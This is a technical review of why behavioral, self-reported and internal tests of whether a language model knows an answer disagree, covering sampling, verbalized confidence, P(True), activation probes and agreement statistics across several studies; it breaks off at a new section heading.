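# Why behavioral, self-reported and internal tests of what a language model knows disagree

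## Five tests of whether a language model knows an answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. When given a question, it sometimes produces a fluent but false answer, which researchers call a hallucination. Developers would like to know in advance which questions a model can answer, so that they can have the system decline the others, search for the answers, or pass those questions to a person.

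Researchers have no agreed definition of knowledge for language models, so they use five basic tests to decide what a model knows. They grade the model's single most likely answer, sample many answers and grade those, ask the model how confident it is, train a predictor of its success, or read its internal activations. Two of these tests have variants, which brings the total to seven measures. Researchers can compare the sampled answers with one another instead of grading them, and they can read the model's confidence from its output probabilities instead of its words. Each measure produces a known label, which is a verdict of "known" or "unknown" for one question and one model. These labels often conflict. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) found that two methods, applied to the same model and questions, agreed only 7% of the time.

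### How a model produces an answer

Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results over all tokens. Aboulalaâ (2026) stresses in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that this output is a probability distribution, not a word. Picking a word is a separate step that can follow different rules.

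Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so it gives the same answer every time. Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.45 comes up in about 45% of draws. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw, and a temperature of 1 leaves it unchanged. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Greedy decoding maximizes each factor in turn, which does not always maximize the product, so it can miss the model's most probable answer.

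A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every token position. These lists are called hidden states, or activations. The model computes the logits from the last layer's hidden states. Those of earlier layers may hold information that never appears in the output, so some researchers examine them. This requires access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Users of a commercial system usually see only its text, and sometimes the token probabilities.

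### Grading, cut-offs and two ways for a score to be good

To decide which answers are right, researchers use an answer key, which lists reference answers, and a grader, which compares the model's answer with the reference. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. One person wrote each question and its answer, a second person answered it independently, and the question stayed in only if the two answers matched. The grader is a language model that marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. If a question asks for a footballer, for example, a response that names both the right one and a wrong one counts as incorrect.

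Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the items are faulty, mostly because the question is ambiguous, the sources conflict or a second answer is also right. They read 300 responses by hand and disagreed with their grader on two. Graders that look for an exact match of words reject correct paraphrases, and this can change the outcome of a study. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compared rules for adjusting a model's stated confidence. The adjusted confidence did better than the raw statement under exact-match grading, but worse when people graded the same 141 answers.

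Most of the tests give a continuous score, so labelling a question as known also requires a cut-off, and the choice can look arbitrary. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, usually counted a question as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right. For a set of hard mathematics problems, few of which met that cut-off, they sometimes lowered it to a quarter. A problem that the model solves on 30% of attempts counts as known only under the lower cut-off.

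Scores can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, three quarters of the answers given a probability of 75% should be right. Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct cases above incorrect ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct case scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

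A confidence signal can be well calibrated but poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, a forecaster who predicts the average rainfall frequency every day is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a wet day from a dry one. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared signals from the Qwen2.5 family on 842 questions. After adjustment, the models' stated confidence had about half the calibration error of agreement among sampled answers (0.033 against 0.068). It also had about half the power to separate right answers from wrong ones, because most of the stated values were near the average. Comparing calibration error alone would therefore favor the less informative signal.

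### From one graded answer to the activations

Greedy correctness is the simplest test. The researcher asks the model the question once, using greedy decoding, and grades the response against an answer key. This shows whether that particular response was right, and it doesn't require access to the weights. In *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) used greedy correctness as the ground truth for judging other methods, "for simplicity and clarity of interpretation".

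A single answer is weak evidence of what a model knows. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, point out that the output can change with the decoding rule or the wording of the question, and that a model can produce a wrong answer while giving a right one a higher probability overall. A single correct answer is also limited evidence, because in their view a model that knows where the Empire State Building is should accept both "NYC" and "New York City".

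Sampling accuracy is the share of correct answers among many sampled for the same question. Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers per question at temperature 1. Like greedy correctness, this test needs only an answer key and the model's text, but it can also measure degrees of knowledge. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) uses this approach to sort facts into four categories, including "WeaklyKnown" for facts that the model never produces greedily but does produce in some samples.

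Luck inflates the measure when a question has many right answers. Kadavath and colleagues give an example they credit to the researcher Owain Evans. If a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 and picks an integer in that range at random, it will be right about three times in four.

Sampling agreement uses the same samples as sampling accuracy but no answer key, and the two are easy to confuse. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers and group them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together. They compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of spread that is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and grows as the answers scatter. If a model is asked for the target of the drug sotorasib and names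 one variant of a protein in some samples and a different variant in others, the entropy is high.

Low entropy shows only that the answers are stable. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat the same wrong answer in every sample, so Farquhar and colleagues do not claim to detect such errors. The grouping can also be wrong. In one of their examples, the method treated the model as uncertain because some samples gave a launch date as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998.

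Verbalized confidence is the model's own report of how likely it is to be right. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model is shown its earlier answer and picks one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (a probability of 0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). Researchers also ask for a percentage, or ask for the model's confidence before it has answered the question. They can collect these ratings from any system that returns text, without an answer key or access to the weights.

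Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, gave a reason to have a model state its confidence. Token probabilities attach to particular wordings, so a claim that can be put in twenty ways may have a low probability in each of them even if the model treats the claim as certain. A stated confidence applies to the claim however it is worded. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that this stated confidence is more than a readout of the answer's token probabilities.

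P(True) sits between self-report and behavior. Kadavath and colleagues showed the model a question and a proposed answer, followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". They did not let the model write a verdict. They read off the probability that it gave to the "True" option. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) spells out one way to do the calculation when the model is to reply with a single word. Pool the scores of all the spellings of "True" into one number t, and those of "False" into f. Then

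P(True) = e^t / (e^t + e^f),

which depends only on the logit margin, t − f. A margin of zero gives 0.5.

P(True) thus prompts the model for a self-assessment, as verbalized confidence does, but takes the number from the output distribution, as sampling does. This is why Mahaut and colleagues call methods of this type a hybrid. The probability shows how wide the margin between the two verdicts was, which a written verdict does not. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B gave only written verdicts, marking its own trivia answers with Y or N, and approved 68% of the wrong ones. P(True) requires token probabilities but not weights, and it can score an answer from any source.

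A trained knowledge head is an extra output that predicts, from the question alone, whether the model will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues built theirs from the 30 graded samples. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They trained the head, together with the rest of the network, to predict the label at the last token of the question. Its output, P(IK), is the estimated probability of a correct answer. Training requires an answer key, but the trained head can score new questions without one.

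Later versions leave the model unchanged. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) train a linear classifier on the model's activations from after it reads the question but before it produces a token. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) does much the same, trying every layer and several token positions. A classifier that takes a frozen model's hidden states as input is called an activation probe.

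What a predictor estimates depends as much on its training target as on its input. Mahaut and colleagues trained their predictor on greedy answers, so it estimates whether the greedy answer is correct, while the head of Kadavath and colleagues estimates how often sampled answers are correct. A predictor also doesn't have to use the model's internal states. The prompts in *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) give a predictor only the name of another model and the text of the question. If this works, some of a head's success may come from recognizing hard questions rather than from anything particular to the model, a concern Kadavath and colleagues raised about their own head.

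An answer probe is also an activation probe, but its input covers both the question and a candidate answer, and it predicts whether that candidate is correct. Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs on about 2,000 questions separate from the test questions. They paired each correct greedy answer with a wrong one found by sampling, and trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two using the model's hidden states. The researcher needs the model's weights, as well as an answer key for training the probe and for identifying the correct candidates in the test.

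An answer probe's output depends on which candidate answer it is given, so the probe can pick out a right answer that the model never produces. A knowledge head takes no candidate answer, so it can predict failure but can't identify the right answer. The tests also depend on one another. For example, Gekhman and colleagues chose training examples that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding, assuming that it probably knows those answers.

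### One question, seven labels

The following example and its numbers are invented. A model is asked "Which river flows through Halvensund?", and the answer key gives "the Velm". The model's first token is "Korrin" (a different river) with probability 0.40, "The" with probability 0.35, or "Velm" with probability 0.25. If the first token is "The", the next is "Velm" with probability 0.80 or "Korrin" with probability 0.20. Every answer ends after the river's name.

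Greedy decoding takes "Korrin", the most probable first token, and the answer is wrong. The label is unknown.

Sampling gives "Velm" 25% of the time and "The Velm" 28% of the time (0.35 × 0.80), so sampling accuracy is 0.53 and the question counts as known at a cut-off of 0.5. Greedy decoding misses the right answer, even though it is the more probable one, because its probability is split between two wordings. Sampling agreement is low because the answers fall into two groups of meaning, with shares of 0.53 and 0.47, and this disagreement is close to the maximum for two groups. A researcher who requires 80% of the samples to agree will label the question unknown.

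When shown its greedy answer, "Korrin", the model states a confidence of 90%, which counts as known. For the same answer, the pooled score is 2.0 for "True" and 2.4 for "False". The margin of −0.4 gives a P(True) of 0.40, which counts as unknown. The knowledge head was trained on many questions about small towns, most of which the model got wrong. It returns 0.35, which also counts as unknown. The answer probe gives 0.71 to the correct answer, "Velm", and 0.22 to "Korrin". This counts as known because the score for "Velm" is above 0.5 and higher than the score for "Korrin".

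| Test | Input | Output | Needs | Question | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy correctness | Question | Right or wrong | Answer key; text output | Was this answer right? | Wrong: unknown |
| Sampling accuracy | Question, many runs | Share of right answers | Answer key; text output | How often are the answers right? | 0.53: known |
| Sampling agreement (variant of sampling accuracy) | Question, many runs | Spread of answers over meanings | Text output | Do the answers mean the same thing? | 0.53 against 0.47: unknown |
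| Verbalized confidence | Question, usually with the model's answer | Number or phrase | Text output | How sure is the model by its own statement? | 0.90: known |
| P(True) (variant of verbalized confidence) | Question and candidate | Probability of "True" | Token probabilities | How strongly does the model favor "True" over "False" for this candidate? | 0.40 for "Korrin": unknown |
| Trained knowledge head | Question | Estimated chance of success | Answer key for training; usually weights | Will the model succeed? | 0.35: unknown |
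| Answer probe | Question and candidate | Estimated chance that the candidate is right | Answer key for training and testing; weights | Is this candidate right? | 0.71 for "Velm": known |

Small shifts in the cut-off change some of these labels. With a cut-off of 0.6, the label from sampling accuracy switches to unknown, and with a cut-off of 0.25, the label from the knowledge head switches to known.

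The tests can also disagree on real questions. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 samples. P(True) was 0.98 for both "Volvo Buses" and the wrong answer "BMW Group". The answer probe ranked both correct candidates above all four wrong ones, so it found the answer if judged by ranking. But its highest score was 0.465, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected every candidate.

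Some of the results in the Halvensund case only appear to conflict. The greedy answer can be wrong while 53% of sampled answers are right, because these are separate facts about one distribution. Other disagreements come from errors. The knowledge head estimated the share of correct sampled answers at 0.35, but sampling put it at 0.53. The head's estimate is too low for this question, even if the head is well calibrated over thousands of others. The model also stated 90% confidence in a wrong answer.

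If most real disagreement is error of this second sort, the tests measure one quantity badly, and better prompts, probes and answer keys should make their labels agree. If most of it is like the gap between the greedy answer and the samples, no improvement will remove it, because "does the model know?" covers several different questions. Ghosh and colleagues concluded that stated confidence, activation probes and sampling agreement "do not behave like interchangeable readings of one quantity". But their evidence comes from one family of fairly small models, and their probes predicted whether the model's answers would agree, not whether they would be right. It is therefore still unclear whether the five tests and their two variants measure one quantity or several.

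## How often the tests disagree

The 7% agreement between two methods comes from a study of multiple-choice questions. Zhao and colleagues applied six methods to Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B and four Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They took the questions from MMLU, which has exam-style questions from many academic subjects, and HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They used 1,000 questions from each benchmark to tune the methods and another 1,000 for testing.

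Each of the six methods either accepts a question as known or rejects it as unknown. Two compare a score with a cut-off chosen on the tuning questions. The score is the probability of the model's answer in one and the model's verbalized confidence in the other. A third method trains an activation probe to predict whether the model's answer is right. The other three have no adjustable cut-off. One prompts the model to say whether its answer is true or false, another prompts it to say whether it needs more information, and the last adds "none of the above" to the options and treats that choice as a sign of ignorance.

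### Measuring agreement between verdicts

The main measure for comparing two methods is decision consistency, the share of questions that get the same verdict from both. Let A1 and A2 be the sets of questions that the two methods accept, R1 and R2 the sets that they reject, and N the number of questions. Then

decision consistency = (|A1 ∩ A2| + |R1 ∩ R2|) / N,

where the bars count the questions in a set and ∩ marks the questions that two sets share.

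Zhao and colleagues also measure overlap. Acceptance overlap is the number of questions that both methods accept, divided by the number that at least one accepts. Rejection overlap is the same ratio for rejected questions. They combine the two in a harmonic mean, which is low if either overlap is low.

Measures of agreement can differ a lot. Suppose that two methods each reject 10 of 100 questions and share only two of those rejections. They agree on 84 questions, accepting 82 and rejecting 2, so decision consistency is 0.84. Acceptance overlap is 82/98, also 0.84, but rejection overlap is only 2/18, or 0.11. The harmonic mean of the two overlaps is 0.20.

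For Mistral, verbalized confidence and "none of the above" had a decision consistency of 0.54 on MMLU and 0.07 on HellaSwag. The activation probe and the question about needing more information also had a consistency of 0.07 with each other on HellaSwag. Zhao and colleagues read the drop from 0.54 to 0.07 as evidence that the methods are unstable. "None of the above" and the question about more information agreed most, with values between 0.62 and 0.89 across models and benchmarks, and the researchers suggest that these two methods use a related signal.

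### How much of the disagreement comes from cut-offs

If two methods accept shares a and b of the questions, they can agree on at most 1 − |a − b| of them. Suppose one method accepts 900 of 1,000 questions and the other accepts 300. Even if all 300 are among the 900, the other 600 get opposite verdicts, so agreement cannot exceed 40%. Two methods that use the same score, and therefore rank every question identically, can still disagree on 60% of the labels if one has a low cut-off and the other a high one.

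Even if their verdicts are independent, the methods agree on some questions by chance. They both accept a share ab of the questions and both reject a share (1 − a)(1 − b), which in the example gives 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34. Ranking the questions identically would therefore raise agreement only from 34% to 40%. The lowest possible agreement is |a + b − 1|, here 20%.

The rejection rates that Zhao and colleagues print for each method allow the same calculation for Mistral:

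| Benchmark and methods | Shares accepted | Lowest possible | Expected by chance | Highest possible | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag: verbalized confidence, "none of the above" | 0.006, 0.932 | 0.062 | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.07 |
| HellaSwag: activation probe, more information | 0.013, 0.936 | 0.051 | 0.075 | 0.077 | 0.07 |
| MMLU: verbalized confidence, "none of the above" | 0.505, 0.938 | 0.443 | 0.504 | 0.567 | 0.54 |

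On HellaSwag, the verbalized-confidence method accepted six questions out of 1,000 and the "none of the above" method accepted 932. With those counts, the two methods had to agree on between 62 and 74 questions, whatever the model knew. The agreement rate of 0.07 therefore reflects how many questions each method accepted, and doesn't show whether they rank the questions differently.

On MMLU, "none of the above" rejected 62 questions, and a decision consistency of 0.54 implies that verbalized confidence rejected about 48 of these. If the two methods' verdicts were unrelated, both would have rejected about 31. The methods therefore pick out some of the same questions, although their overall agreement is only slightly better than chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance agreement, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. It is roughly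 zero for this pair on HellaSwag and 0.07 on MMLU, so most of the apparent difference between the benchmarks disappears.

High agreement also needs to be corrected for chance. "None of the above" and the question about more information each rejected fewer than 7% of the HellaSwag questions for Mistral. Two unrelated methods with those rates would agree on 88% of questions by chance, which is about the same as the highest agreement between any two methods in the study.

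The cut-off was chosen to give the fewest wrong verdicts on the tuning questions, which probably explains the extreme rejection rate. Mistral answered only about 37% of the HellaSwag test questions correctly, so a method that rejects everything is right about 63% of the time. If the confidence scores barely separate right answers from wrong ones, no other cut-off does much better. On the test questions, the fitted cut-off gave 631 correct verdicts, the same number as rejecting all 1,000 would have given.

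The disagreement still matters to anyone who uses these verdicts, because a system that followed verbalized confidence would decline 994 of the questions and one that followed "none of the above" would decline 68. But the way to fix this would be to set the cut-offs differently, and it won't be clear how far the underlying scores conflict until that is done.

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) gives an idea of how much disagreement remains when each score has a better cut-off. It covers Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four sets of 500 short questions. For each score, Chauhan chose the cut-off with the largest gap between the share of wrong answers it flags and the share of right answers it flags. This rule gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so it doesn't reward flagging every answer when most are wrong.

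Chauhan then compared, for the wrong answers only, the best sampling-agreement score with the best of the token-probability scores, which include P(True). The two disagreed on 21% to 42% of the errors. A model can repeat one wrong answer in every sample while giving its tokens low probabilities, in which case only the token score flags the error. Only the sampling score flags it when the model gives a different wrong answer each time with high token probabilities.

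Part of that range is noise. One of the four sets contains unanswerable questions, on which nearly all the scores performed close to chance, and two uninformative scores will often disagree. The result for Llama 3 8B on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA is more informative. Sampling agreement and P(True) were about equally good at ranking, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.79, but they disagreed on 25% of the wrong answers. Two scores that each independently caught three quarters of the errors would disagree on 37.5%. Better cut-offs therefore leave substantial disagreement, but far less than the 93% on HellaSwag.

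### The same method applied twice

Disagreement between two methods means less if each method also gives inconsistent results when a question changes only superficially. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding spaces or typos to the questions, or by shuffling the answer options so that the correct one always moved. Shuffling reduced consistency the most. For Mistral on MMLU, the answer-probability method had a combined overlap of 0.74 between the original and the version with added spaces, but only 0.40 when the options were shuffled. The overlap for verbalized confidence on Llama 3.1 8B fell to 0.31. The activation probe was more consistent for these two models, at 0.60 and 0.66.

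Shuffling the options changed the model's answers as well as the tests' verdicts. Among the questions that the answer-probability method accepted in both orders, Mistral gave the same answer only 66% of the time. Zhao and colleagues assume that the order of the options doesn't change what a model knows, so a reliable method should return the same verdict in both orders. But a test that estimates whether a particular answer is right should sometimes change its verdict when the answer changes. The shuffling result therefore reflects both faults in the tests and instability in the model, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that unstable answers may explain some of it.

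An easy worked example had an even larger effect on the method that asks whether the model needs more information. Zhao and colleagues put a simple question, such as "What is 2+2?", before the real one. For this method, the example ended with the reply "No". Mistral's rejection rate on MMLU dropped from 14% to 1% or less, and the combined overlap fell to 0.04. The researchers think the model was probably copying the pattern.

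Summary scores can hide such changes. Mistral judged its own answers true or false, and a measure of how well its rejections matched the wrong answers stayed at 0.50 when the prompts changed. But the combined overlap after shuffling was only 0.46, so many rejections had moved to other questions.

The overlap measure can also be low when most verdicts match. Some of the fitted cut-offs were as high as 0.98 or as low as 0.01, and Zhao and colleagues tried replacing these with 0.5. For verbalized confidence on HellaSwag with typos added, this raised the combined overlap from 0.13 to 0.41 but lowered decision consistency from 0.87 to 0.58. Before the change, most questions were rejected under both versions of the prompt, so many verdicts matched but few questions were accepted under both.

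Larger models did not reliably make the methods more stable. The combined overlap after shuffling the MMLU options developed as follows in the Llama 3 family:

| Method | 1B | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| "None of the above" | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

Only answer probability improved with each increase in model size. Agreement between methods did not steadily improve either. The model's true-or-false judgments matched the other methods' results about half the time at every size.

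Some of the low values for large models are misleading, though. On HellaSwag, the verbalized-confidence method accepted almost every question for the 70B model, with or without extra spaces. Acceptance overlap was 1.00, but rejection overlap was zero because there were almost no rejections. The harmonic mean of the two was therefore zero, which indicates complete inconsistency even though the verdicts were nearly identical.

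Labels based on grading a model's answers can also change when the test is repeated with different decoding settings. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) counts a question as known if at least one of several differently worded instructions elicits a correct answer. For Llama models, these labels agreed 85% of the time across decoding settings, although the text of the responses was identical only 34% of the time. Where two settings give opposite labels, another test can match only one of them. If two sets of labels agree on 85% of questions, a third test can therefore agree with them on at most 92.5% on average.

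### Comparing scores without a cut-off

Rank correlation doesn't require cut-offs. It is 1 if two scores put the questions in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. Ghosh and colleagues used it to compare verbalized confidence, an activation probe and sampling agreement. They registered their hypotheses and pass marks in advance.

Their five models are all from the Qwen2.5 family. Four are instruction-tuned, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the fifth is a 7-billion-parameter base model without instruction tuning. The questions came in six tiers. Three tested factual recall, using PopQA questions about popular subjects, PopQA questions about obscure subjects, and SimpleQA. The other three tested reasoning, using GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and an easier and a harder tier from the MATH benchmark. Each of the 30 combinations of model and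 tier had 500 questions.

Across all test questions, raw verbalized confidence and the probe's output had a rank correlation of 0.086. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted the scores to match each model's accuracy in each tier, the correlation rose to 0.83. They attribute most of the increase to differences in difficulty. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly in one tier and 10% in another, and two scores carry no information about individual questions. Adjustment turns both scores into 0.8 in the first tier and 0.1 in the second. The scores now correlate perfectly, but neither predicts which questions within a tier the model will get right.

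The raw correlation is also low in models other than Qwen2.5. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared verbalized confidence with the probability of the chosen option, using 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models and eight classification tasks. When they averaged each score over every combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation was 0.48. Across individual questions, it averaged only 0.135. A developer deciding whether to show a particular answer needs the scores to agree on individual questions.

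Zhang and colleagues also found that the correlation tended to rise with size in base models but stayed flat or fell in instruction-tuned ones. They attribute this to how little the scores vary. Large instruction-tuned models often give their chosen option a probability near 1 and state a confidence near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to correlate. A low correlation can therefore come from tightly clustered scores as well as from conflicting information.

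The Qwen2.5 results also clearly show compression. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "CERTAIN" to "NO_IDEA", and as a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two and a pass scored zero. If verbalized confidence measured one stable property of the model, the three formats should rank the questions similarly. The registered threshold for passing this test was a correlation of 0.60. The measured correlations were 0.126 between the number and the label, 0.247 between the label and the choice to pass, and −0.069 between the number and the choice to pass.

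The models stated a confidence of 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but they passed on 26.8% of those same questions when they had the option. A right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses two, so a model with a probability p of being right can expect p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points from answering. Answering therefore scores better than passing, on average, whenever p is above two thirds, and a model that acted on a 90% chance of success would never pass. The stated number and the decision to pass can't both reflect the same degree of confidence, so a low correlation between "verbalized confidence" and another test may depend heavily on how the researcher asked.

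The probe and sampling agreement matched better, with moderate correlations in most combinations. But Ghosh and colleagues trained the probe to predict sampling disagreement from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. For training, they labelled a question "inconsistent" if the spread of its ten sampled answers was above the median for that model and tier. The probe's agreement with sampling is therefore partly built in, and is not independent evidence that the model's activations and behavior reveal the same knowledge.

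The probe may also have relied on features of the question unrelated to the model's internal processing. To check this, Ghosh and colleagues trained a classifier using only the question's word counts, weighted by how unusual each word is. They compared it with the probe at the first layer where the probe became informative. This layer was on average about 7% of the way through the network for factual recall and 28% for reasoning. The word-count classifier did at least as well as the probe in nine of the 11 recall combinations. On obscure PopQA questions, for example, its AUROC was 0.79 for the 7B instruction-tuned model, compared with 0.70 for the probe.

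The analysis included only combinations where the probe beat the word count at some layer, so the probe was guaranteed to win at its best layer in all 11. At that layer, it reached 0.86 in the same example. The size of its advantage at later layers suggests that the hidden states add information beyond the wording, but the early signal may come only from recognizing questions that look hard.

Other pairs of scores agree closely without being trained to match. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 measures of uncertainty on the same responses from three open models. Some of the better measures ranked the responses very similarly, despite requiring different amounts of computation. But the link between uncertainty and hallucination was often weak, and the order of the measures from best to worst changed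 substantially between tasks and models. The average agreement between tests therefore depends on which tests a researcher includes, and including several versions of the same signal will raise it.

### Splitting the Brier score

Correlation shows whether two scores move together, but not which one is more useful for predicting correct answers. For this, Ghosh and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. If predictions are grouped into bins of similar probability, the score splits into three parts:

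Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between the predicted probability in a bin and the share of correct answers there. It measures calibration error, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between the share of correct answers in a bin and the overall share. It is high when the bins separate right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty is c(1 − c), where c is the overall share of correct answers. It is the same for every signal tested on the same questions.

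In an invented set of 100 answers, half are right. A signal assigns a probability of 0.9 to 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 0.1 to the other 50, of which 10 are right. In both bins, the prediction differs from the share of correct answers by 0.1, so reliability is 0.01. Those shares, 0.8 and 0.2, each differ from the overall 0.5 by 0.3, so resolution is 0.09. Uncertainty is 0.25, and the Brier score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17. A signal that always predicts 0.5 would score 0.25 on the same answers.

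Ghosh and colleagues had all three signals for 842 test questions, from ten of the 30 combinations. The models answered 28.15% of these correctly, which gives an uncertainty of 0.202.

| Signal, after adjustment | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.1713 |
| Activation probe | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 |
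| Sampling agreement | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.1465 |

The parts add up to the Brier scores except for small differences due to the grouping. Sampling agreement gains several times more in resolution than it loses in reliability. Compared with always predicting the average, sampling agreement reduces the Brier score by about 28%, the probe reduces it by 25%, and verbalized confidence reduces it by 15%. The probe comes close to sampling even though it was trained to predict consistency, not correctness, and it needs only one pass over the question. Sampling takes about ten times as much computation as a single answer.

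The same 842 questions provide another example of a disagreement that a cut-off creates. At a cut-off of 0.5, Ghosh and colleagues found 86 questions with low verbalized confidence but high confidence by the other signals, and only nine with the reverse. This imbalance is weak evidence of a tendency to understate confidence, because in nine of the ten combinations adjusted verbalized confidence never exceeded 0.5, so it could hardly ever count as high. In an earlier run of the analysis, the researchers subtracted sampling agreement from verbalized confidence without using a cut-off, and the average difference was −0.006. The differences had a standard deviation of 0.114, so the two signals did diverge on particular questions, but neither was generally higher.

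### An earlier comparison that favored trained probes

Sampling agreement did best on those 842 questions, but not in the earlier comparison by Mahaut and colleagues. They tested eight open models from the Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 47 billion parameters, half of them instruction-tuned. They compared trained probes, average token probabilities, verbalized confidence, the probability of a "Yes" reply and the consistency of ten sampled answers.

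Mahaut and colleagues used two tasks. The first was to tell true statements from false ones. They took facts from T-REx, a collection drawn from Wikipedia, and made false versions by swapping in another item of the same type, such as a different country of birth. The second was to predict from a PopQA question alone whether the model would answer it correctly. A question counted as known if the model's answer under greedy decoding was correct, which was true of only about 11% to 27% of the questions, depending on the model. They tested sampling consistency only on the second task because it requires the model to produce answers.

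They measured the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of accepted cases that are positive, and recall is the share of all positive cases that the method accepts. The area summarizes precision over every cut-off, so a badly placed cut-off can't affect it. A random ranking gets a score roughly equal to the share of positive cases, which is 0.5 for the balanced statements and 0.11 to 0.27 for the questions.

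The trained probe was the most reliable method on both tasks. On the statements, it beat average token probability by about 0.3, and only verbalized confidence for the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B came close. On the questions, the methods without training mostly scored near or below chance, and the main exception was the instruction-tuned Falcon 40B. Sampling consistency, the type of signal that performed best for Ghosh and colleagues, was one of these methods.

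The two results are compatible because the studies gave the probes different targets. Mahaut and colleagues trained theirs on about 11,000 PopQA questions to predict whether the model's greedy answer was correct, the same label they used for the test. They acknowledge that this training gives the probe an advantage over untrained methods. The untrained methods also worked under unusual conditions. For example, the token-probability score measured how predictable the question was, because there was no answer to score. The ranking therefore shows that hidden states contain information useful for predicting whether greedy answers are correct, but not that probes measure knowledge better in general.

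Some of the probes' advantage was specific to their training data. When Mahaut and colleagues applied probes trained on T-REx statements to statements made from PopQA, the scores fell by 0.15 to 0.31. The scores still ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8, above the 0.5 expected by chance, so some of what the probes had learned applied to the new statements.

Rewording a statement, like shuffling the options, can change a method's results for particular facts while its overall accuracy stays the same. Mahaut and colleagues rephrased each statement in about eight ways and applied the same probes. The overall scores hardly changed, and the probe's estimates for many individual facts were also steady. For other facts, the estimates had a standard deviation of up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough for the same fact to be rated confidently true in one wording and confidently false in another.

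## The view that a model knows what it reliably answers

When tests disagree this often, one option is to make one of them the standard, and the oldest candidate is the behavioral test. On this view, a model knows the answer to a question if it reliably gives that answer when asked, and the other tests are ways to predict or explain its answers.

The case for this view is strong. Anyone who can use the model can repeat the test, even without access to its weights. The result doesn't depend on a theory of what hidden states represent. Researchers who disagree about whether a probe detects knowledge or something correlated with it can still agree that the model answered "Vienna" in 28 of 30 samples. The test also measures the answers users receive. Someone who asks about a drug dose doesn't benefit from a correct answer that the model represents internally but never gives.

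The definition does not specify what counts as reliable or what counts as asking, and most difficulties with behavioral tests come from these two gaps.

### From filling blanks to answering questions

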